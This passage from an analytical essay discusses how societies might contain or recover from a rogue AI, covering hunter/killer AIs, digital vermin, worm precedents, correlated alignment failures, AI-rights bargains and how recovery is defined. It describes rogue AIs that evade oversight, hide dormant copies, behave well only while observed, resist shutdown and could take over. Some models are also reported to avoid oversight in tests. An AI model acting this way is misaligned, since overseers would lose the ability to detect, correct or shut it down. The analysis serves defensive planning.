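### Digital vermin

Vermeer considers specialised AI tools more likely to work than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, though he calls them highly speculative. He proposes one kind to deprive the rogue AI of computing power and another to remove the AI itself.

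The first kind is "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing time, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would resemble malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers, except that their calculations would be useless. To compete with a capable AI, they would need to break into well-defended machines and modify themselves to suit each one.

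Digital vermin would slow down everybody else's programs as well as the rogue AI. On a hospital server, they would take computing resources from the patient records system as much as from the AI. At best, they could contain the AI, and someone would still have to remove it.

Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis. But he treats it as optional, because the rogue AI might find and use it, and because stopping the AI might matter more than the clean-up. That may be reasonable if human survival is at stake. In a lesser disaster, vermin without a kill switch would leave people with a permanent second hazard.

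Programs that modify themselves could also lose the switch. If a chance modification has disabled it in one of every million copies, and there are 50 million copies, 50 will survive when people press it. The switch won't work on any of their descendants either.

### Hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's second proposal is a "hunter/killer AI" that would enter the machines where the rogue AI had spread and delete it. Vermeer thinks it would need to break into systems and stay there, defeat an opponent that adapts, and either be under human control or have goals that match those of humans. He considers the first requirement realistic because the rogue AI would presumably already be able to do the same.

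The other two requirements may be incompatible. Suppose the hunter must ask a person before it deletes anything, and an answer takes five minutes. If the rogue AI can move to another machine in ten seconds, it could move 30 times while the hunter waits. Without such limits, the hunter might keep up, but people would have released a second AI with advanced hacking skills and little supervision. Vermeer thinks it possible that no system could be both effective enough and controllable enough.

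He also describes his tools as narrow AI models whose agency (their capacity to pursue goals on their own) has been removed or restricted. A system that hunts an intelligent opponent across unfamiliar networks seems unlikely to fit that description.

More computing power might ease the conflict. A rogue AI may have to run on many hacked devices, whereas governments could give a hunter whole data centres. By the estimate described earlier, a botnet of more than two million devices would have the computing power of at most about 40 H100 chips. A hunter with 10,000 of those chips would have about 250 times as much, which might make up for the time it lost waiting for approval.

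This advantage depends on Vermeer's stated assumption that more computing power makes an AI more capable in practice. It would shrink if the rogue AI had its own data centre. Governments trying to contain the rogue AI could also destroy the advantage by closing data centres that the hunter needed.

Gruetzemacher lists the use of AI against AI in his mildest class of measures, which comes before any large closure of data centres. Following that order would keep the defending AI's hardware running. But a defending AI that breaks into millions of private machines does not seem mild, so the classification fits only those that stay on networks whose owners have agreed to use them.

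An AI used to remove the rogue AI could do serious harm even if it stayed under control. Suppose the rogue AI is on 10 million of a billion machines, and the AI hunting it detects 99 per cent of the infected machines but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones. It would flag 9.9 million infected machines and 9.9 million clean ones, so if it wiped everything it flagged, half the wiped machines would have been clean. A second check that makes different mistakes would prevent many of these errors, but it would take time.

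### The Welchia worm

Hunter/killer software has a small precedent. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread around the world through a flaw in Windows. A week later, another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix, and restarted the machine. Its unknown author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia removed Blaster from many computers, but it searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic overwhelmed networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy's internal network, and in September it disabled the State Department's visa-screening system for several hours.

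Welchia also had an easy target. Blaster could not adapt, the way to delete it was widely known, and Microsoft had published the fix a month before. A hunter/killer AI would need to be more capable than Welchia and probably more aggressive. It might also have no trustworthy fix to install, since the rogue AI could have compromised the software company's servers.

Police have since removed malicious software in a more controlled way. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a program called PlugX from more than 4,000 American computers. French investigators had gained access to a server that controlled PlugX, and the program had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command, obtained court warrants and had the command sent to the infected computers.

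The PlugX cleanup didn't use a program that spread by itself, so there was no second worm that could get out of control. It worked because PlugX accepted commands from its control server. Full copies of a rogue AI might not accept commands from anyone, but if the AI directed ordinary infected devices from a few servers, whoever seized those servers could perhaps clean the devices in the same way.

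### How the original failure could repeat

Alignment methods are the techniques developers use to make an AI system do what people intend. If they failed in the rogue AI, they may also have failed in other systems built with the same methods, including the one used to remove the rogue AI. This would be a correlated alignment failure, in which several systems fail for a shared reason.

A simple calculation shows how much one failure could matter. Suppose that before the disaster, people think there is an 80 per cent chance that the methods are sound, in which case 1 per cent of systems fail. There is a 20 per cent chance that the methods are unsound, in which case half of all systems fail. The chance that any one system fails is then

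0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.108

or about 11 per cent.

Now one system fails. Of the 0.108, 0.100 came from the possibility that the methods are unsound, so the chance that they are unsound rises from 20 per cent to 0.100/0.108, or 92.6 per cent. The chance that the next system fails becomes

0.074 × 0.01 + 0.926 × 0.50 ≈ 0.46

The defender's estimated chance of failure would rise from 11 per cent to 46 per cent. Suppose that the defender either removes the rogue AI or fails and becomes a second one. At 11 per cent, the defender is worth using unless a second rogue AI would do more than about eight times as much harm as the removal would prevent. At 46 per cent, that limit falls to about 1.2 times.

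Extra copies of the same defender would not help, because they would all have the same weights. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an online essay, mentions an extreme version of this problem, in which all copies of one model plan in secret and then go rogue at the same moment. If the defenders were copies of that model, they would go rogue too.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic if the methods have a good record. If five systems built with these methods had behaved well before the sixth failed, the chance that the next one fails would be about 15 per cent. But those five systems count as evidence only if people would have noticed a fault in them, and a system that misbehaves only when it has a real chance of escaping could look fine for years.

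### Do different models share flaws?

A defender from another developer would be safer if its flaws were independent of the rogue AI's, but the evidence on whether they would be is mixed. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

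One reason may be that developers train models on other models' output. In this process, called distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model. Distillation saves a lot of work, but a student can inherit its teacher's persistent errors no matter how much data it gets, according to *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026). The paper also mentions OpenAI's allegation that ChatGPT was a teacher for the Chinese model DeepSeek. If that is true, two competing companies may have produced related models.

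A student can even pick up traits that nobody can see in the data. In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student on them. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. This is called subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that misalignment and unsafe behaviour can pass to a student in the same way.

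The most worrying case for a defender is a trait that nobody knows to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) is about this case, and gives the example of a politically biased model that writes code used as training data. The bias could reach the next model even though the code has nothing to do with politics. After a disaster, developers might not know how much of their training data the rogue AI had written.

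But the effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the weights instead.

The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. When the researchers removed the opening instructions used in the student's training, the figure fell to 13 per cent.

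*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student model even when the teacher only scores what the student writes.

Using a different family of models seems to help. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* finds that hidden traits pass much less strongly between different models than between copies of the same one. But in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers gave one of Alibaba's Qwen models five false identities, one at a time, and trained Google's Gemma on its output. Although they had removed every mention of the identities' names, Gemma came to rank the false identity first in all five cases. The paper warns developers not to treat a change of model family as a reliable safeguard.

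This research shows that unrelated-looking data can carry a flaw, but most of it uses fairly small models and harmless traits, such as a favourite animal, so it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial systems. It is still enough reason to avoid building a defender from the rogue AI's base model or training one on text that the rogue AI may have written.

A defender might also judge other AI systems too leniently. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Scoring a model's output generously is very different from sparing a rogue AI, so these findings are weak evidence about what a defender would do, but they are a good reason not to let a model decide alone whether a closely related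 model is safe. In artificial tests, some models have also acted to avoid oversight, so a defender that behaves well while observed may still be untrustworthy.

### Safer kinds of defender

To remove the AI, people could use a weaker model that they have tested thoroughly. Suppose the weaker model has a 46 per cent chance of being faulty before testing. If the test catches 90 per cent of faulty models and passes every sound one, a model that passes has about an 8 per cent chance of being faulty. If the test catches only half of the faulty ones, the chance is still 30 per cent.

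A weaker model could help with much of the work, even if it might lose a direct fight with the rogue AI. GLM-5.2 was probably less capable than the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, but it could still read their log. It helped that the log was complete, which a more careful attacker might have prevented.

Narrow tools are safer still. For example, a program that compares files with the fingerprints of known good versions has no goals that could go wrong, and people can check its results on another machine. Such tools suit the staged rebuilding of computers described earlier. But they do the same thing every time, so a rogue AI could learn what they look for and avoid it.

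Other developers help to the extent that their methods are independent. In the earlier example, a defender built with entirely separate methods would still have its original 11 per cent chance of failure after the disaster. If there were an even chance that its methods were the same as the misaligned AI's, the figure would be about 29 per cent. Companies could help governments estimate how independent a defender is by recording, before any disaster, which models they used to train others.

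Requiring human approval would limit the damage from any kind of defender, but people couldn't approve thousands of actions one at a time fast enough to keep up with an attack. They could instead approve rules, such as permission to delete any file with a particular fingerprint. A single rule could apply to a million machines, so a mistake in it could affect all of them. It would be sensible to test each rule on a hundred machines first and to keep a copy in isolated storage of whatever the defender deletes.

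The limits also have to hold if the defender ignores its instructions. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told The Straits Times that agents need technically enforced boundaries on which systems they may access and when they must stop or ask for approval. For example, a defender with read-only access to a network can't delete the wrong files, even if its training went badly.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more fundamental change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper that Vermeer cites among ways to keep AI systems in check. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would form theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer.

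After a disaster, responders could ask such a system how likely it is that a given machine holds a copy of the rogue AI, or that deleting an account would stop a payment network. The system could also estimate the chance that each action a hunter proposed would cause harm, and block any action above a set limit. That limit would have to account for the number of actions, because if a hunter took 17,000 actions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, about 17 of them would be harmful.

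Scientist AI would be trained to explain things rather than achieve goals, so it might not share the flaw that produced the rogue AI. This could be its main value as a defender. But nobody has yet shown that a system of this kind can match the best agents, and the rogue AI could mislead it by falsifying the data it learns from. People could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would remove the most copies of the rogue AI and having a program carry out every answer. The result would be much like a hunter/killer AI.

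## Could the result be a lasting conflict instead of a recovery?

If neither technicians nor defender AIs can remove every copy of a rogue AI, a society could spend years between disaster and recovery. Public health officials are in a similar position, having fought hundreds of infectious diseases and eradicated only one that affects people, smallpox.

### Six possible outcomes

Disease specialists distinguish degrees of success against a disease, and Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (1998) describes the version discussed at a 1997 workshop. Control reduces a disease to a level that people in the area accept. Elimination brings new infections to zero in one area. Both last only as long as the work against the disease continues. Eradication permanently brings infections to zero everywhere, so the work can stop.

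The first three outcomes in the table are these grades adapted to AI. "Suppression" replaces Dowdle's term "control", which already has another meaning in this subject.

| Outcome | Meaning | What people would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Eradication | No copy that could resume the harm exists outside human custody | No relapse for years after every special measure has ended |
| Local elimination | No copies are running in one country or network | Every new intrusion there comes from somewhere else |
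| Suppression | Copies keep running, but people can accept the damage | Damage stays below a stated limit, and rises if the work lapses |
| Standoff | Neither side can defeat the other at an acceptable cost | Both can still do serious harm, and attempts to change the balance fail |
| Accommodation | People let the AI keep running on certain terms | People stop trying to remove it and leave it some hardware |
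| Human defeat | People cannot regain control at any price | The AI can block or reverse what governments decide, and keeps doing so |

Dowdle has one more grade, extinction, which means that the germ no longer exists even in a laboratory. No disease has reached it, not even smallpox, because two laboratories still hold the virus. A rogue AI would probably not become extinct in this sense either, because investigators would want to keep a copy of the weights.

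Suppression and a standoff differ in how much harm the AI could still do. People have suppressed an AI whose copies can only send junk email from old television boxes, but they are in a standoff if it could black out a city whenever they tried to remove it from those boxes.

Officials might claim a higher grade than they have reached. Health agencies sometimes aim to eliminate a disease "as a public health problem", which allows some infections to continue. A conference group found this confusing and, in conclusions published by the CDC, the US public health agency, suggested dropping the word "elimination" and stating how far the disease had declined. A government could similarly announce that it had eliminated an AI "as a threat" while thousands of copies were still running.

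A recovery and a lasting conflict are hardest to tell apart when nothing happens, because dormant copies of the AI are silent too. Suppose people think there is an even chance that some copies survived, and that any survivors would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing themselves each year. After five quiet years, the chance that copies remain is still 37 per cent. If the yearly chance of survivors revealing themselves were 90 per cent, a single quiet year would reduce the chance that copies remain to 9 per cent. People could therefore learn more by reconnecting a small region first than by waiting another year, if a dormant copy there would act.

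A rogue AI also looks like a poor candidate for eradication by Dowdle's three main criteria. The first is an effective way to interrupt the spread, which people might have because they can close software flaws and isolate machines. The second is a practical test for infections that could spread further, but no scan can reliably find a dormant copy of an AI. The third is that the germ depends on humans and has no other host. Smallpox met this criterion, but a rogue AI does not, because its weights can be stored on any disk.

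In 1993 a task force examined more than 80 infectious diseases and judged only six eradicable. Earlier campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws had failed. Such judgments can change as tools improve, but it would be sensible to aim first to suppress the AI and then to eliminate it locally, without promising eradication.

### Conficker

People suppressed the Conficker worm for years without eradicating it. It began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Its author wanted a botnet, and every day the infected machines checked a different set of 250 internet addresses for new instructions. The author needed to register only one of them. A group of companies and researchers, later called the Conficker Working Group, worked out how the worm chose the addresses and blocked or registered them first.

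Conficker's author adapted by writing a new version that was due to start generating 50,000 addresses a day on 1 April 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security. The defenders had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block those addresses.

With 50,000 addresses to block instead of 250, defenders were much more likely to miss one. If they blocked each address with 99.99 per cent reliability, they would miss at least one on about 2 per cent of days with 250 addresses and on more than 99 per cent of days with 50,000. Each miss mattered less, though, because a machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000.

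The group twice made small errors in March 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). Those errors let the attackers update part of the botnet. In April the attackers used it to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it.

Apart from that, the group kept the author from controlling the botnet, which its members considered their biggest success. The group's chairman, Rodney Joffe, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* that "the operation was a complete success, but the patient died". The members saw not cleaning the infected machines as their biggest failure.

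Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker, although the attackers had abandoned it. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that national centres for cleaning up botnets had made no visible difference. Infections even seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that an abandoned worm was not worth removing. But the machines were still vulnerable, and some were also infected by another botnet, GameoverZeus. In 2017 the security company Trend Micro still counted more than 2.5 million Conficker infections, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. That figure may count some machines more than once, so it doesn't show that infections were rising again.

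Conficker was easier to suppress than a rogue AI would be. An infected machine could do little new without instructions, so blocking the addresses they came from removed most of the danger. A full copy of an AI could carry on alone. The comparison is closer if the AI instead directs ordinary infected devices from a few servers. In either case, containing the AI would probably weaken the pressure to remove it completely, as containment seems to have done with Conficker.

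### Containment with no end date

Gruetzemacher thinks the only surefire way to neutralise a rogue AI is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, but expects that the AI would then keep quiet and that people would be very tempted to restore what they had switched off.

The more countries are involved, the more likely it is that at least one will lift containment. If 50 countries each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 40 per cent that year and 92 per cent within five years. One country's lapse would do less damage if its neighbours had already eliminated the AI locally and could filter traffic crossing their borders.

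People also get tired. The Rendon Group recommends preparing for a "long term battle" from the start. It suggests rotating duties and hiring two or three people to organise the volunteers, who had jobs of their own. Containing a rogue AI would take a far larger permanent staff, and a government would have to keep paying them through years when nothing seemed to happen.

Replacing the computers eventually becomes cheaper than keeping the restrictions. If restrictions cost a country 2 per cent of its output every year and new computers would cost 20 per cent of a year's output once, replacement pays for itself after ten years, provided the new computers are free of the AI. A government could also keep only the cheapest restrictions. For example, power stations might stay off the internet permanently while homes and shops reconnected. Many people could live with that indefinitely, and it would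 protect the systems whose loss would do the most harm.

### Could a standoff last?

The main reason to think so is that people would control most of what a powerful AI needs. They run the chip factories and power stations, and computers wear out. If the AI lost a fifth of its hardware every year and could not replace it, it would have about 11 per cent left after ten years. People could also keep developing newer AI systems while the rogue one fell behind. The rogue AI might still be able to do enough damage to discourage a final attack. Human enemies have lived with this kind of balance for a long time. For example, the Korean War stopped with an armistice in 1953, and the two sides have never signed a peace treaty.

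In the Korean standoff, both sides can see the line between them, but people might not know where a rogue AI was running, while it could learn their plans through hacked phones and cameras. It might also get stronger without anyone noticing. Training a better model takes a lot of computing power, and the AI might hesitate to build a successor whose aims could differ from its own, as its developers did when they built it. Improving its tools and methods would be less risky. It could also replace failing hardware by breaking into new machines.

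The most serious threat to a standoff is probably people helping the AI. A company might shelter it for money, or a government might do so for military advice. A highly capable model needs about 13 advanced chips by the estimate given earlier, so an ally with a modest server room could run one, and an ally with a large data centre could run thousands. People would still own all the chip factories, but some people would be on the AI's side. A standoff therefore looks stable only while nearly everyone who owns a lot of computing power cooperates against the AI.

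One participant has described a tabletop exercise in Washington based on AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress written as a story. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. An AI openly went rogue, and the players shut it down internationally by unplugging the servers. But they needed a few months to secure everything, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find a way to expand. The participant thinks the players made their position worse by also switching off the AI systems that might have competed with it.

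This is one person's recollection from about a year later. The players "lost" because they agreed on what would probably happen next, so the exercise is evidence of what informed people feared, not evidence that a few computers could run an AI capable of recovering from that position. The hardware limits described earlier are a reason to doubt that they could. The point about switching off competing systems is more useful because it doesn't depend on how the game ended.

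### Fearon's commitment problem

Even if both sides prefer a truce to fighting, they might fail to keep one. The political scientist James Fearon studied this problem between states. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that each prefers to fighting. His paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why rational enemies fight anyway.

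One reason the two sides may fight instead of settling is that each has private information about its own strength and a reason to hide or exaggerate it. In 1904 Japan's military leaders privately rated their chances against Russia at about even, while Russia's leaders were confident of winning. Japan might have gotten a better offer by explaining its plans, but that would have made the plans less likely to work. A rogue AI could be in the same position. If it revealed a flaw in a power grid to prove that it could shut the grid down, engineers would fix the flaw.

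The other reason is a commitment problem, which arises when one side can't be trusted to keep a bargain after it becomes stronger. Suppose people and a rogue AI are fighting over something worth 1 in each of two periods, such as control of a country's data centres. People would win a fight now with a probability of 0.8. If they wait, the AI will spread, and their chance in the second period will be only 0.4. Fighting costs them 0.1 once, and the winner keeps everything from then on. For people, fighting now is worth

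0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5

If they wait, the most the AI can offer them in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period the AI is stronger, so it needs to offer only what people could get by fighting then, which is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.3 = 1.3

and people fight now.

This leaves both sides worse off than they could be. If the fight also costs the AI 0.1, it can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. A peace that gave people 1.6 and the AI 0.4 would be better for both. But even if people got everything in the first period, the AI would have to promise them 0.6 in the second. By then 0.3 would be enough to keep them from fighting, and nobody could make the AI keep its promise.

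Neither side has to misjudge the other for this to happen. Fearon stresses that the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Making the fight more damaging wouldn't necessarily help. If people lost 0.3 in the fight instead of 0.1, fighting now would be worth 1.3 to them and waiting only 1.1, because the AI could then offer them less.

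People's incentive to attack depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If their chance of winning fell only from 0.8 to 0.7, waiting could be worth up to 1.6 and they would have no reason to attack. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind Fearon's different commitment problems. A truce with an AI that can double its copies in days is therefore less likely to hold than one with an army that takes years to build.

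A long standoff would favour people, because the rogue AI's hardware would wear out while people built newer AI systems under their own control. This is the strongest argument that people could outlast the rogue AI, but the same trends would give it a reason to attack before it became too weak, so the standoff might end in a fight.

A truce is even harder to keep if a surprise attack gives the attacker an advantage. Suppose people would win with a probability of 0.7 if they struck first but only 0.4 if the AI did, and a fight would do each side damage equal to 0.1 of the value of whatever was at stake. People would need at least 0.6 of the stakes to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and the AI would need at least 0.5. Those shares add up to more than 1, so no division would give both sides enough to keep the peace.

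Fearon points out that a rising state can avoid attack by limiting its own strength. In the two-period example, people would have no reason to fight if their later chance of winning stayed at 0.6 or above. An AI might keep it there by running only on machines that people could switch off, if people could confirm that it had no others.

The model leaves out a lot, including uncertainty about the odds. People facing a rogue AI would not know them, and that might make governments delay even when the odds favoured acting. Fearon himself thinks the fear of a stronger rival usually causes wars only in combination with other problems. Governments could also have a commitment problem with one another. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this kind of distrust could lead to war between states racing to build advanced AI. States that suspected each other of sheltering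 a rogue AI might have a similar problem.

### Could people make a deal with it?

Some legal scholars think laws could make promises between people and AI systems credible. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving highly capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal doesn't depend on AI being conscious and doesn't include a right to vote.

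One argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A company that owns an AI sharing 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shared 80 per cent, so it has a reason to switch the first one off. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act against it. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

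Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler solutions. The first is for people to promise never to switch the AI off. They couldn't convince the AI that they would keep this promise as AI systems became more powerful, and a right not to be switched off would help the AI only at people's expense. The second is for the two sides to sign a single peace contract. If either side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side couldn't sue.

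Small contracts might work where a large one would fail. For example, people could give an AI some computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each deal would leave both sides a little better off, and over many years the gains could become enormous. If either side destroyed the other, it would give up all future trade. Fines and other penalties could also start to deter an AI that owned property, since it would have something to lose.

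In the two-period example, trade that gave people an extra 0.3 in the second period would raise the value of waiting to 1.6, enough to prevent the fight. But this works only if the AI can't take the same benefits by force.

Trade also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to offer even if AI were better at every job. Suppose that in an hour an AI can finish 100 research tasks or 10 repairs, while a person can finish one of either. The AI gives up ten research tasks for each repair it does, so it gains if a person does the repair in exchange for fewer than ten. The person gives up only one research task to do the repair, so they gain if they get more than one in return. This is a sound argument for trade between parties that respect each other's property. It doesn't show that trade is always more profitable than theft, especially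 if the AI wants the land and electricity that people use.

Salib and Goldstein don't claim that these rights would prevent every conflict, and they mainly aim to stop a war from starting. Bargaining with an AI that has already caused a disaster would be harder.

A deal with the AI would be hard to verify. Scientists can test a cancer drug before giving the AI anything in return, but nobody can prove that it has no other copies. Giving it computing power as its side of the deal would also make it stronger. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands. As Fearon explains, the Finns refused largely because they didn't trust Stalin not to use the advantage to demand more. People could reduce this danger by letting the AI use computers in a building they controlled instead of giving it hardware to keep.

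Courts could enforce ordinary contracts by seizing the AI's money. If it had $10 billion in bank accounts and a 50 per cent chance of losing it all for a breach, the threat should deter it from breaches worth less than $5 billion. The threat would not deter a takeover that put the AI in charge of the banks and the courts. If such a takeover were possible, peace would depend on the AI continuing to value trade more than victory. Fearon illustrates the danger with two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to an open gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't make them trustworthy, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

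It is also unclear who would sign for the AI. A company has a registered name and usually some assets, whereas a new copy of an AI can appear in minutes with neither. Copies with the same weights can have different instructions and memories, so a promise by one might not bind the others. People could pay only registered copies and stop all payments if any copy attacked. That would give registered copies a reason to report the rest, but it would also let a single hostile copy end the agreement. If the disaster was an accident involving thousands of uncoordinated agents, there might be nobody to negotiate with.

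Finally, rewarding an AI for causing a disaster could encourage others to cause one, just as paying ransoms encourages more ransom demands. Salib and Goldstein's proposal largely avoids this problem if governments grant the rights before any attack, to AI systems that obey the law. After an attack, governments would need to make sure that an AI never got better terms by attacking than it could have got peacefully. They could still offer something to copies of the AI that surrendered or revealed where other copies were hiding.

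The safest deals for a government already in a standoff with the AI would be small and easy to reverse. The government might let the AI keep running in one monitored building as long as hospital networks were not attacked. If the attacks continued, the government could cut the building's power. It would have lost little, and it would have learned that the AI would not or could not control its other copies.

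## Is "recoverable" the right way to classify such a disaster?

A country that has suppressed a rogue AI, or reached a truce with one, might have full shops and working hospitals while copies of the AI are still running. Some officials would say the country had recovered, and others would say it had been lucky so far. This could happen even if they agreed on every fact, because people who study catastrophes use "recoverable" to mean different things.

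### Permanence, potential and price

The philosopher Nick Bostrom judges disasters by whether the loss is permanent. His 2002 essay defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed lesser disasters as endurable. But in a 2013 paper he counted "recurrent collapse", in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers without ever maturing, as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, an AI that kept returning could cause an existential catastrophe even if people recovered every time.

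In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). He doesn't require the destruction to be total, so a collapse that left a remote chance of recovery would still count.

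The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control to include cases where regaining control is extremely costly as well as cases where it is impossible, so the term covers both recoverable and unrecoverable disasters. The definition is also based on control, while Bostrom and Ord classify disasters by how good the future could be.

These measures can give different results. If a swarm of weak agents ran on television boxes forever and only sent junk email, nobody could regain control of them, but humanity's potential would be intact. Conversely, a government might destroy every copy of an AI by cutting the power for so long that civilisation collapsed permanently, leaving people in control of very little. Gruetzemacher says that cases where recovery is impossible will vary in severity and need not mean extinction, though he expects most of them to leave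 people permanently worse off.

### Possible, likely, or already decided

"Recoverable" can also blur the difference between what is possible, what is likely and what has happened. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) illustrates the difference with a grim dictatorship that takes over the world. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably expect it to win within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the dictatorship permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Recovery has not happened and is not possible, but it is likely on the evidence most people have.

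The same could be true after a rogue AI disaster. Officials might honestly report that recovery was likely when hidden copies of the AI had already made it impossible, or despair of recovery even though the last drive holding its weights had failed a year earlier.

If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, nobody can be sure one has occurred until much later, since even a firmly established dictatorship might fall. Greaves therefore considers definitions based on expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests 90 per cent or 50 per cent as a reasonable fraction.

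This raises a puzzle about bad news. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that the dictatorship is permanent. They value the future at 100 if it isn't, at 5 if it is, and at 0 if humanity dies out at once. The expected value is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5

If they then learn that the dictatorship is permanent, the figure drops to 5, a loss of 94 per cent. Under a definition that updates on the news, the discovery itself would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to measure the difference the discovery makes while holding fixed whatever has already happened, a method called counterfactual imaging. Learning about the dictatorship doesn't make it permanent, so the figure stays at 90.5.

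By the same reasoning, finding a dormant copy of an AI ten years after a disaster would not be a relapse. It would show that the danger had been greater than people thought, but if they could delete the copy, they would reduce that danger. A government that treated every such find as a failure would give its investigators a reason to stop looking.

### Keeping the label because survivors have options

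In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that AI would cause a "Chernobyl" that year or the next. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, he meant an attack that caused a huge power failure or brought down the financial system. "We could recover from it," he said, adding that it would make world leaders take notice. One of his examples was a hack that stopped global payments for a week, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report of the same interview. Hinton compared the summer's incidents with agents to the smaller nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

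The best reason to call such a disaster recoverable is that survivors can keep trying to rebuild. If they still have farmland, tools and people who know how to use them, one failed attempt doesn't rule out another. Societies have recovered from enormous losses before. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, and civilisation continued, although the population took generations to recover.

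The label also affects what officials do. In Gruetzemacher's framework, impossible cases need no plan for response or recovery. If officials wrongly put a disaster in that category, they might abandon people they could have helped. Wrongly calling a disaster recoverable would usually be a smaller mistake that wasted some effort, unless hope of recovery led them to do something as destructive as setting off an electromagnetic pulse.

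But the disruptions in Hinton's examples are temporary. Restoring payments after a week is much easier if the AI that stopped them is gone. NDTV reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has warned that no single kill switch will solve every such problem.

Hinton doesn't think people could recover from every AI disaster. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he says there is a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity and that a superintelligent AI "could easily get rid of us".

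Whether people recovered from Chernobyl depends on whether recovery means restoring the power supply or the town. The plant's other reactors were soon producing electricity again, but the town of Pripyat is still empty after forty years.

### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would not get a second attempt against a sufficiently capable AI. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to apply the lesson if the first serious failure killed everyone. Gruetzemacher cites the book for the assumption that such incidents are unmanageable, and he thinks this assumption is why so few researchers have studied how to manage them.

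Their position implies that even ten successful recoveries might be very weak evidence that people could recover from an attack by the next, more capable AI. An AI that could defeat people would have little reason to reveal itself before it was ready. If people notice an attack, survive it and start rebuilding, the AI probably wasn't capable enough to win, so whatever they learn from recovering comes from a weaker opponent. Those recoveries could also make people overconfident.

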